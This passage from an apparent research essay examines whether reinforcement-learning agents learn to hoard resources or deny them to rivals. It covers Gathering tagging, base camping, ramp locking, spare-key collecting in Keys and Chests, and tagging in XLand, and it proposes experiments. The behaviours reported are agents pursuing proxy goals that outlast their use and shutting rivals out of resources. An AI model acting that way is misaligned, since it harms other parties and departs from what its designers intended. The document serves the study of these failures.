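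Competitive players also bounced the ball off the side walls more often, 0.87 times per hit compared with 0.01 for fully cooperative players. These bounces can make the ball harder for the opponent to reach, which is a small act of denial. But in competitive Pong the opponent's miss is itself worth +1, so this is weak evidence about denial as a means to something else.

### Waiting in the other team's base

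Capture the Flag is a team game in which players take a flag from the opposing base and carry it to their own. A player can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play five-minute matches in teams of two. Some agents learned to wait in the opposing base for the flag to reappear, which human players call base camping.

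The way the agents earned reward complicates reading base camping as denial, although a camping agent does control an area that matters to its opponents. Agents rewarded only for the match result learned nothing, so the successful agents received extra reward for 13 kinds of event, including picking up the flag and tagging an opponent. The training process adjusted how much each event was worth. Thirty agents trained together, and an agent much weaker than another copied the stronger one's network and rewards, with occasional random changes. As a result, event rewards that helped agents win tended to spread.

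Agents camped early in training, when picking up the opposing flag earned a relatively large reward. An agent waiting where the flag appears is well placed to collect that reward. Later, the reward for picking up flags fell, the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled, and agents spent more time defending their own base. Behaviour and rewards changed together within one training process, but the researchers did not vary the rewards to test how behaviour would change.

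Agents may camp to collect flags faster rather than to hinder opponents. If one player carries a flag home while a teammate waits for the next one to appear, the team collects flags faster even in an empty arena. Jaderberg and colleagues tested agents without opponents to measure navigation. Agents with a two-speed memory, one part of which updates more slowly than the other, averaged 37 flags per match, while agents without it averaged 23. Only agents with that kind of memory camped. The researchers credit the higher score to a strategy for coordinating with a teammate, and waiting by the flag could well be part of that strategy.

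Researchers could count how often agents camp with and without opponents, or make the flag reappear in a random place and retrain the agents. If agents camp just as much without opponents, camping is a way of collecting flags and not a form of denial. Without that evidence, the case mainly shows that an incentive is not enough by itself to produce camping, since agents without the two-speed memory played the same game and never camped.

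### Recent experiments with scarcity

Newer work varies scarcity in richer settings but rarely measures denial. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied populations of AI agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. He switched scarcity and individual reinforcement learning on and off, among other factors. When the resource was scarce, learning made dangerous overloads more common. Whether learning helped or harmed depended on the ratio of capacity to population. As in Gathering and the orchard, learning under scarcity can hurt the group. But an agent that crowds a resource keeps others out only by taking up capacity itself, so overloads are not evidence of denial.

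*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) varies how fast a wild plant grows and how strongly agents discount the future. The agents learned to water a useful plant until it became abundant, and they foraged and moved around much less as they did so. Larger populations were vulnerable to cheaters, although continued learning could protect the farming. The study is a helpful corrective to Gathering because its agents can respond to scarcity by increasing the supply. In Gathering, the supply of apples is fixed, so an agent can get more only by taking a rival's share.

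In the grid world of *In Trust We Survive* (2026), agents earn reward only for the resources they collect themselves. Adding a trust mechanism to the learning method reduced conflict over 30 runs and left the shared resource in better condition, with the same individual reward. This result contradicts the sceptic's maze story, because changing the learning method would make no difference if the rules and the reward alone determined how much agents fight.

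Language-model agents also respond to scarcity, but their pretraining makes them a poor test of the objection. In *The Energy Society* (2026), cutting available jobs from 12 to 6 per round had mixed effects, and two of the five agents became more successful at hard jobs. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and could reproduce no further, while GPT-4o agents in the same position kept exploring. Both models were under the same rules, so the rules don't explain the difference.

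### Which denials are instrumental

Harming the opponent directly raises an agent's reward in a zero-sum game, but not in Gathering. The rows with plentiful apples in the earlier table show the difference. An agent rewarded only for its own apples loses 5 by tagging, so it should leave its rival alone. If its reward were instead its own apples minus its rival's, much like OpenAI Five's subtraction, a 25-step time-out would bring it 7.5, and it should keep tagging even when there are more apples than it could pick.

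Leibo and colleagues found little aggression where apples were plentiful, so their agents were not learning to hurt rivals for its own sake. No zero-sum game can provide that check. This gives a rough ranking of the cases, with the most clearly instrumental denial at the top:

| Case | Value of the opponent's loss by itself | Reward for the act of denial | Was the incentive varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
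| Tagging in Gathering | None | None | Yes, through apple supply and time-outs |
| Tagging and holding territory in the orchard | None | None | Partly, through the beam and the walls |
| Locking ramps | One side's points are the other's losses | None | Partly, through changes to the arena |
| Base camping | Helps win the match | Possibly, through rewards for flags and tags | No |
| Hard-to-reach shots in competitive Pong | +1 for every miss | The same +1 | Yes, through the reward |
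| OpenAI Five's denies | Subtracted from the enemy average | 0.15 each | No published count without the reward |

Ramp locking ranks above camping because hiders earn nothing from locking a ramp until it keeps a seeker out. It ranks below Gathering because hiders succeed exactly when seekers fail, so the experiment can't distinguish denying a rival a tool from simply doing well.

Low-ranked cases are still useful, because many real contests are close to zero-sum and an agent trained for one will probably look for ways to weaken the other side. But Gathering is better evidence than Dota 2 that agents interfere with others even when they aren't rewarded for the others' losses.

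### Does it matter that the behaviour pays?

The usual reply to the sceptic is that learning what earns reward is what "instrumental" means. An agent that tags when apples are scarce and stops when they are plentiful is behaving as the theory predicts, like Omohundro's chess robot.

The reply works well for Gathering and the orchard, where agents are rewarded for apples and learned on their own that removing a rival gets them more. It fails for Pong, where the agent is rewarded when its rival misses. It also proves less than people sometimes want, because by this definition nearly everything useful that an agent learns is instrumental. The wolves waited for a partner because doing so earned them more reward. The simulated foragers in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) learned to gather in groups for the same reason, although they were rewarded only for finding targets.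 If "instrumental" covers cooperation as easily as denial, applying it to the agents' behavior with the ramps gives no further reason for alarm.

The sceptic can more convincingly reply that designers chose the scarcity and the rivalry. Leibo and colleagues picked the range of regrowth times. If they had tested ten slow rates and one fast one, most of their agents would have been aggressive. The proportion of aggressive agents in such a study therefore depends on which settings the designers chose to test. The designers also supplied a beam that works at a distance and takes only time to use. And as Perolat and colleagues point out, their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official, which is how groups of people are usually thought to manage a shared resource.

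The sceptic is right that these games cannot show how common such conditions are, but the claim that the conditions are artificial is weaker. In the orchard, the agents began with plenty of apples and created the scarcity themselves by learning to harvest well. Territories also form without a game designer imposing them. Perolat and colleagues cite lobster fisheries in which fishers divide up the water, and a laboratory game, similar to theirs, in which people spontaneously divided up a shared resource.

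How common the conditions are also depends on how many resources an agent can use. Agents in Gathering leave each other alone once apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, because an agent that can only be in one place has no use for the extra apples. If an agent could spend ten apples on a second picker, it could use more apples, and a supply that used to be plentiful could become worth fighting over. Omohundro's argument assumes agents of roughly that kind, for which more resources nearly always help. A sceptic could answer that many goals are easily satisfied and many resources are useless beyond a certain amount, as extra territory was to AlphaGo. Theorems about large sets of goals address part of this disagreement. Researchers could address another part by letting agents in Gathering buy pickers and checking whether the peaceful settings stay peaceful.

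## Testing whether the habit outlasts its use

Retraining agents under new incentives, as in Gathering and Pong, does not establish what a trained agent has learned. An agent that collects resources because it helps will behave the same as one that collects them whenever it can, while collecting remains useful. To tell them apart, researchers can train an agent where the behaviour is useful, freeze its policy so it stops learning, and then move it to a setting where the behaviour is useless.

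The hide-and-seek hiders could be tested in an arena with walls too high for any ramp, where dragging ramps away and locking them would waste preparation time. How often they still locked ramps would need to be compared with how often two other groups did. Hiders trained from the start in the high-walled arena would show how often agents lock ramps after learning that ramps don't matter, and hiders acting at random would show how often it happens by accident. The hiders being tested would also have to play well in other respects, because a policy that plays badly in unfamiliar surroundings might lock ramps for no reason.

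Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on, not for one that simply stops doing anything sensible. One of their experiments tests hoarding directly.

### Twice as many keys as chests

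Keys and Chests is a maze game adapted from one of the Procgen games, a set of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels. An agent that touches a key adds it to its inventory. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so it made sense to collect every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

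Standard training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner.

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviours in their experiments were consistent across several training runs. For this game, however, they report only the average return, not the number of keys collected. The return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Hoarding could explain the drop, but the return would also fall if the test levels had fewer chests to open. A replication should record both the keys collected and the steps spent on detours for them, since picking up a spare key on the way to a chest takes no extra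 steps.

### What the spare keys cost

Suppose a test level has ten keys and three chests, and each of the seven spare keys takes five extra steps to fetch. An agent that collects all ten keys before opening any chest opens every chest 35 steps later than if it had skipped the spares. With a discount factor of 0.99, that delay would reduce the agent's return by about 30%, since 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70.

But Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999, and 0.999³⁵ is about 0.966, so the same 35-step detour reduces the value of later rewards by only 3.4%. If each chest is worth 1, the delay lowers the total for all three by about 0.1, while running out of time with one chest unopened lowers it by nearly ten times as much. Under these settings, collecting spare keys is a serious mistake mainly when it leaves too little time to open the chests.

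Even if the training levels had included spare keys, the reward would have only weakly discouraged collecting them, as long as the agent still had time to open the chests. The hoarding is therefore not evidence of a strong preference for keys. A version with a discount factor of 0.99, or with a small penalty for each step, would be a harder test of that preference.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

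*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with better controls. The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for running into a monster. If the agent is holding a shield when a monster reaches the agent, the monster and the shield both disappear. Monsters chase the agent and have a 20% chance each turn of moving twice, so the agent can't outrun them for long. Collecting a shield earns no reward, and shields have no use once the monsters are gone.

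The researchers trained ten agents on episodes of 25 steps, ten on episodes of 100 and ten on episodes of 200. A monster is almost always around during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields to apples does about as well in a 25-step episode as one that prefers them only while monsters remain. The researchers discarded the best and worst agents from each group and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

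The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, so they were probably just walking over them by chance. Without that baseline, an observer might have mistaken these pickups for hoarding.

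The 25-step agents could see the whole grid, including whether it had any monsters, and shields had never earned them a reward, but they mostly lacked experience of a grid without monsters. Shah and colleagues place their behaviour in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when they help.

The rules and the reward were the same for all three groups, so the length of the training episodes is a convincing explanation for the difference. The result does not show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, and say that such examples provide little evidence of how likely the failure is in practice.

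In another of their games, an agent never stops learning, so it is possible to see what happens when a habit starts to reduce its reward. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree on each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the game it was playing, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the forest never recovered. Chopping earns reward directly, so this is not a case of instrumental acquisition, but it does show that further training can correct a greedy habit as long as the habit hasn't already destroyed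 what the agent needs to learn from.

### How training can miss the habit

The 25-step agents saw too few grids without monsters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how rare such corrective experience can be before training may fail to learn from it.

The test compares a true goal, such as opening chests, with a proxy goal, such as collecting keys as well as chests. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so training on it can't steer an agent that pursues the proxy optimally away from that proxy. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are roughly non-distinguishing, and most levels with 10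 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing.

Let V(π) be the average return of a policy π on the true goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a share β of the test levels. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so let ε be how far short of the best it may stop. The first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π with

V(π) ≥ best possible − ε in training, and

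V(π) < best possible − βC in the test.

This policy is also the best possible one for the proxy goal in the test.

The proof builds a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the permitted ε. For example, if 2% of training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.02 on average in training, but it loses more than 0.5 in a test made up entirely of levels with a margin of 0.5.

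The theorem shows that such a policy can appear well trained. The policy that training finds depends on the learning method and the network. The proof allows for the largest possible loss on each distinguishing level, and a habit that causes a smaller loss is even harder to remove. If hoarding spare keys lowers the return on a distinguishing level by 3.4%, making 10% of the training levels distinguishing would lower a hoarder's average return by about 0.34%.

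### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Ordinary training maximises the expected value, the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare it with training on regret. The regret of a policy on a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where θ is the level and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for the mix of levels on which the agent's average regret is largest, and the agent trains to make that regret as small as possible.

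Made-up numbers show why the two methods can prefer different policies. Suppose the best possible return is 0.90 on every level:

| Policy | Return when keys are scarce | Return when keys are plentiful | Average if 1% of levels have plentiful keys | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every key first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.896 | 0.40 |
| Take only the keys it needs | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.890 | 0.01 |

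Expected-value training favours the hoarding policy unless more than about 2.4% of the levels have plentiful keys. Below that proportion, the levels where hoarding does worse are too rare to outweigh its small advantage on the rest. The minimax-regret method favours the policy that doesn't hoard, regardless of the proportion.

The second theorem makes this general. If the largest average regret of a policy is within ε of the smallest achievable, then on the test levels

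V(π) ≥ best possible − ε.

A policy that played every level as well as possible would have no regret on any of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the test mix. This argument assumes that the agent can observe which level it is on, that the adversary can reach the levels that matter, and that training gets close to the minimax solution. The guarantee can weaken if the agent can't observe everything.

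If the adversary picks the levels with the lowest returns, the agent could spend its training on impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, for most training mixes about 80% of the levels in the adversary's store were unsolvable. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary that chooses levels by regret, and measures it accurately, leaves them out.

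### Ten keys and three chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then rebuilt Keys and Chests on a 13-by-13 grid. An episode ended after 128 steps, or earlier if the agent had opened as many chests as the level allowed. They trained agents for 400 million steps with a discount factor of 0.999. They varied the share of levels with plentiful keys from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents without any such levels and others only on them.

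Agents trained on expected value misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels had plentiful keys. The researchers also measured the average number of keys in the agent's inventory during the test, which is a better measure of hoarding than the return. With only three chests to open, an agent carrying more than three keys is probably overcollecting. The training mixes that produced low returns also produced agents that carried more keys.

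The minimax-regret methods can't calculate the agent's largest regret exactly, so they use estimates. One of them, prioritized level replay, stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on them again. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, these alterations moved walls and objects but kept the number of keys and chests the same.

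Both methods require a figure for the best possible return on each level. The researchers first supplied the exact figure, which their program found by checking 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect keys and open chests. With the exact figure, ACCEL largely prevented the failure even when only one level in 100,000 had plentiful keys.

The method failed when it had to estimate the best return from the highest one the agent had achieved so far. In Keys and Chests, the adversary then picked levels with plentiful keys no more often than chance, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.9, the agent averages 2.4, and its luckiest attempt earned 2.5. Its true regret is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.1. An agent that always wastes time on spare keys has no good game of its own to compare with. This seriously limits the method in larger games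 such as StarCraft II, where nobody can list every sensible order of play.

The adversary also has to be able to find levels that expose the habit. If the original mix contained none, the main version of ACCEL couldn't create any. Versions that could change the number of keys and chests, or move the cheese in the other mazes, filled their stores with such levels. But someone still has to permit the relevant change, which takes some idea of what the proxy might be.

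In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had a language model suggest the missing situations and judge the agent's behaviour in them. They tested this only in a cheese maze, which has nothing to hoard, and it improved results for seven of ten ranges of cheese positions.

### Did the agent come to value keys?

An agent that valued keys only as a means of opening chests would stop collecting them once it had one for every chest, much as Omohundro's chess robot should have no interest in resources that don't help it play chess. The key collector kept collecting past that point, which is evidence that training can leave an agent pursuing a former means after it has stopped being useful. This is slightly different from instrumental convergence, in which an agent pursues something because it is useful for its goals.

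This could mean that the agent came to value keys. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an attractive proxy because the agent encountered them more often than it earned rewards. Alternatively, the agent may have learned a rule, such as "go to a key if there is one, otherwise go to a chest", that worked in training and was never corrected.

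Neither paper's definition of goal misgeneralization settles which of the readings is right. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be seen as performing that task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal internally or wants it. Langosco and colleagues use a formal test to compare how well a goal and a simple reactive policy each explain the agent's path. They checked the test on paths generated by a fixed rule of taking the shortest route to one particular square, and it classified these as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. An agent following a good enough rule about keys would presumably be classified as goal-directed too.

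The uncorrected rule seems the better explanation so far. In both the key and shield experiments, the original training did little or nothing to discourage collecting too much, and the habit disappeared in agents whose training included enough of the missing situations. Agents trained only with plentiful keys had the opposite problem and did worse when keys were scarce, which also suggests that agents learn whatever suits the levels they see. Agents also chased keys they already held, which an agent that wants to hold keys has no reason to do. The chasing is not conclusive, though, because an agent that valued keys could mistake the pictures in its inventory for more keys.

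*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence for something like values. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often unfamiliar ones, and recorded which it reached first. The tests used 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

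If an agent has consistent preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the object pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the training did not require the agents to be this consistent.

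The agents also stayed drawn to features of the first object after training on the second, even when the two objects had no feature in common. In these runs, the second stage contained only the new object, so an agent never lost anything by being drawn to the old one. The result looks like a value that outlasts its use, but it is also what we would expect if training had left the old rule uncorrected. A fairer test would keep the old object in the maze as a distraction, so that approaching it would delay the agent. Brown and Young trained other agents with distracting objects, but their finding about persistence comes from the agents trained without them. The agents also reached only one object per episode, so they had no opportunity to hoard.

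Language-model agents are similarly drawn to keys. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. In a version of the task where the key had no use, 75% of the agent's non-optimal moves were towards it. That figure should be compared with a chance baseline, since a random step on a grid brings an agent closer to a given object about half the time. This tendency could also come from pretraining, as it could in other language-model agents.

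A frozen network with no memory, like the one in Keys and Chests, only turns the current screen into an action. To say that it values keys can therefore mean little more than that it steers towards them in a wide range of situations and makes consistent trade-offs to get them. A narrow rule should break down sooner. Some tests could show the difference:

| Test | If the agent values keys | If it follows "nearest key first" |
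|---|---|---|
| One key nearby, three together slightly further away in the other direction, and time to reach only one group | It goes to the three | It goes to the one |
| A chest nearby and a spare key at varying distances | It gives up on the key beyond some distance | It goes to the key at any distance |
| Spare keys added to the inventory when no chests are left | The critic may predict a higher return | The critic has no reason to predict more |

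Checking the critic's predictions would be the weakest of these tests, because they may not match the policy's behavior. Langosco and colleagues found such a mismatch in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end during training. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions the critic valued most. The first two tests need only the frozen policy and some new mazes, so researchers could run thousands of trials without further training.

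## Testing whether the habit carries over to new games and worlds

The agent that collected too many keys was still playing Keys and Chests, and only the proportions of keys and chests had changed. People who cite such cases usually have the broader worry that an agent that learned to stockpile or shut out rivals in one game will do the same in a different one. Testing this requires putting the agent in a new game and counting how often it does either.

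### What can carry over

Earlier training can help an agent with a new game in several ways. The agent may keep its ability to perceive and remember things, such as recognising a box or recalling where it saw one. It may keep skills, such as dragging a box to a wall. It may also keep a tendency, such as locking any tool an opponent could use.

Researchers usually measure transfer by the score on the new task, which combines the effects of everything the agent carries over from earlier training. Suppose an untrained agent scores 10 points in a new game. A previously trained agent gains 6 points because it navigates better, but loses 2 because it still has a habit of gathering wood it doesn't need. It scores 14, and the researchers report successful transfer. They can't tell from that score that the agent would have scored 16 without the habit. They couldn't identify the habit from a low score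 either, since poor navigation could also produce one.

### Five new tasks for hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues took agents trained on hide-and-seek and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents first trained on count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. Their reward for reaching a situation for the Nth time was 0.1/√N, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth as much as the first.

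| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Lock and Return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
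| Construction from Blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The shelter result is surprising because hiders spend many millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the three gains came from reusing features (the network's internal descriptions of what it observes) and that reusing skills is much harder.

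They also compared agents fine-tuned from each of the six stages of hide-and-seek, and the results support this. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as agents from later stages, so learning to build and lock seems to have added little. On Lock and Return, which relies on memory, performance rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first.

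None of the five tasks could have shown denial, because each has only one agent. Two of them also reward locking directly, giving 5 points for each correct lock and deducting 5 for undoing one. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the network's final layer, which turns its features into actions, and this could have erased a tendency to lock things.

Construction from Blueprint would be fairly easy to turn into a test of the habit. It has eight boxes and at most four sites, so at least four boxes are always spare. Researchers could take hiders from the last stage, which had learned to lock unused boxes, and put them in a similar room with their network's final layer intact. They could then compare how many spare boxes these hiders and agents from the first stage lock. The hiders would need a way to learn that no seekers are coming, because otherwise locking the boxes could be ordinary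 caution.

Baker and colleagues ran one test without further training. They put the agents in arenas with three or four ramps instead of two, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually. The hiders probably still locked most of the ramps, but the researchers report the reward and not the number of locks. Locking ramps was also still useful in these arenas, so the result shows that the skill carried over to a slightly larger problem, but not that the agents would keep locking ramps when it no longer helped.

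### Generating the rules as well as the map

A stronger test of transfer changes the agent's goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a 3D environment where a program generates both the worlds and the games.

The program builds each world from tiles of floor and ramp and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other, the tagging gadget, removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position.

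A game gives each player a goal built from four relations (being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it) and their opposites. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while the opponent is not near a black cube. A player gets a reward of 1 on every step when its goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and it can't see the other players' goals.

Random combinations of goals almost never produce fully opposed players, so the program adjusts the goals until the game reaches a chosen level of competitiveness. Stooke and colleagues define competitiveness as the fraction of reward-giving combinations of conditions that reward some players but not all. Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Three of the four combinations reward at least one player, and two of those reward only one, so competitiveness is 2/3. But both players could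 satisfy their goals for nearly the whole game without interfering with each other. Someone looking for denial should therefore check whether the players need the same objects rather than rely on the competitiveness figure.

The researchers set aside test games and worlds. During training, the program rejected any world that matched a test world and any game that matched a test game, even if the games matched only after swapping colours. The test set had 1,678 pairs of worlds and games, each played with seven different sets of co-players, for 11,746 tasks. There were also 42 handmade tasks that the agents never trained on.

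A held-out game can still be close to the training games. The agents had never played hide-and-seek, one of the handmade tasks, but they had trained on games in which their goal was to see the other player while that player pursued some other goal. Hide-and-seek was therefore a new combination of familiar parts. Playing it does test generalisation, but less severely than moving from StarCraft to Go would.

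### What the XLand agents did to their rivals

Many of the handmade games involve rivals. These are the ones that come closest to denial:

| Held-out game | What earned reward | What the final agent did |
|---|---|---|
| King of the Hill | Being the only player on the top floor | Stayed there and pushed the other player away |
| Capture the Cube | Having both players' cubes on its own base | Usually took the opponent's cube home |
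| Rock-paper-scissors with spheres, against an opponent that always wants the yellow one | Holding a sphere that the opponent's sphere doesn't counter | Stole the yellow sphere and held on to it |

In all three games the goal includes a condition on what the rival has or does, so the agent earns reward fairly directly by denying the rival. The stolen sphere is the most interesting case because the agent could have left its opponent alone and picked up the purple sphere, which counters yellow, but it did not seek that sphere out. Still, scoring with yellow requires that the opponent not be holding it, so the theft satisfied two conditions at once.

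Stooke and colleagues briefly mention a behaviour that is better evidence. The agent tagged another player that was holding an object relevant to the agent's own goal, whatever the other player intended to do with it. They list this among behaviours that are useful in general rather than optimal for a specific task. Tagging a player earns nothing in such a game unless it helps the agent get the object, so this looks like denial as a means to the agent's goal, and it seems to appear across many goals.

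The agent can't see the other player's goal, so tagging may be a sensible precaution. Two counts would help to show whether it is also a habit. The first is how often the agent tags players holding objects it has no use for. If it rarely tags them, it is responding to what it needs. The second is how often it tags a player who is already carrying an object to where the agent wants it. If it often tags such players, that would mean it interferes even when this reduces its reward. Stooke and colleagues describe the tagging but don't give either count.

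The researchers did measure interference in two other games, using 13 copies of the agent saved at equal intervals during the last phase of training. In the first game, the agent could score by putting either of two equally distant spheres on an orange floor, while the other player needed to put the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Copies from later in training more often chose the sphere the other player did not need, although this didn't necessarily earn them more.

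This is the opposite of a growing habit of taking what rivals need. But the experiment used a single world, and the game's definition always makes yellow the contested colour, so agents that had merely come to prefer purple spheres would have produced the same result. Swapping the colours would rule this out.

The second game was a version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. The cooperative option required the other player to see a yellow pyramid. The dominating options required the agent to see the pyramid while the other player could not. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with a copy of itself, but it tended to dominate copies saved early in training. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner. Because the agent shut out some opponents more than others, it was not following a fixed rule of denial.

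XLand provides much less evidence about hoarding, because each evaluation world contains exactly one object of each colour and shape. An agent that needs a purple sphere can't collect a spare. Agents also can't learn to avoid termination, since every episode lasts 900 steps.

### An agent that learns the new game as it plays

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand and trained a successor agent called AdA. The new version of XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Its main addition is production rules, which turn objects into other objects. If a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of these rules from the player.

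AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets between attempts but AdA's memory does not, so it can learn the rules in one attempt and use them in the next. Its network weights don't change during the test. The team drew training tasks from a large pool generated in advance, dropped those that failed a comparison with a policy that does nothing, and prioritized those on which AdA's estimated regret was high. The test included handmade tasks that AdA had never seen, and the team reports that AdA adapted to them about as quickly as people do.

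The team emphasises the abilities to experiment, use the results and refine a solution, which an agent could have whether or not it hoards. The design would still help test for hoarding, for two reasons. First, production rules use objects up, so a mistake can leave the agent without something it needs, which gives it a possible reason to keep spares. Second, the repeated attempts separate what the agent already brings to the test from what it learns there. Gathering spares on the first attempt could be prudent, since the agent doesn't yet know the rules. If it still gathers them on the fifth attempt, after finding that they never help, prudence is a much weaker explanation.

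### New partners in a familiar game

Denial depends on other players as well as on objects, so a habit of denial might also carry over to players the agent did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents over 80 test scenarios, some of which involve sharing resources or other social dilemmas. The scenarios revealed weaknesses in standard training methods that were not apparent from the agents' training scores.

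Melting Pot tests agents in the game they trained in, but with unfamiliar players and no further training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version, explains that agents should already know the game when the test begins. A good result therefore shows that agents can cope with unfamiliar players, but not that their behaviour carries over to a new world.

The lone tagger in the orchard, which guarded a patch of apples from eleven unarmed agents, shows why a score in this kind of test needs care. In a made-up version, guarding the patch takes time that the agent could have spent picking 10 apples:

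| Strangers | Apples if the agent guards its patch | Apples if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strip every tree they reach | 50 | 20 |
| Stay on their own side of the map | 50 | 60 |

An agent that always guards its patch scores 50 in both rows, which is excellent against the greedy strangers but poor against the restrained ones. To find out whether territorial behaviour carries over, researchers would have to count tags and exclusions, and check whether the agent guards less when the strangers leave its apples alone.

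*CoDreamer* (2024) trained and tested agents on four of the original Melting Pot games but left out the test scenarios, so its results don't involve unfamiliar players. It also replaced the players' individual rewards with a shared total. Under that reward an agent gains nothing by taking an apple from another player, so the scores can't be evidence of whether rivals deny each other resources.

### An experiment that would test the habit

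To test hoarding directly, researchers could train agents in many games where spare material is useful, then move them to new games where it is useless. In each generated game, the agent has to finish a job that uses up some material, such as bridging a river with planks or heating a house with coal. The only reward is 1 for finishing before the time limit.

The experiment needs two groups of agents with the same network, learning method and amount of training:

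- For the stockpiling group, material sometimes breaks during the job, so an agent with spares finishes more often. The breakage rate varies from world to world but is never zero, which gives the agents a reason to adjust their stock to it.
- For the control group, nothing ever breaks, but the jobs need more material. These agents gather about as much in total and become just as good at gathering, but spares never help them.

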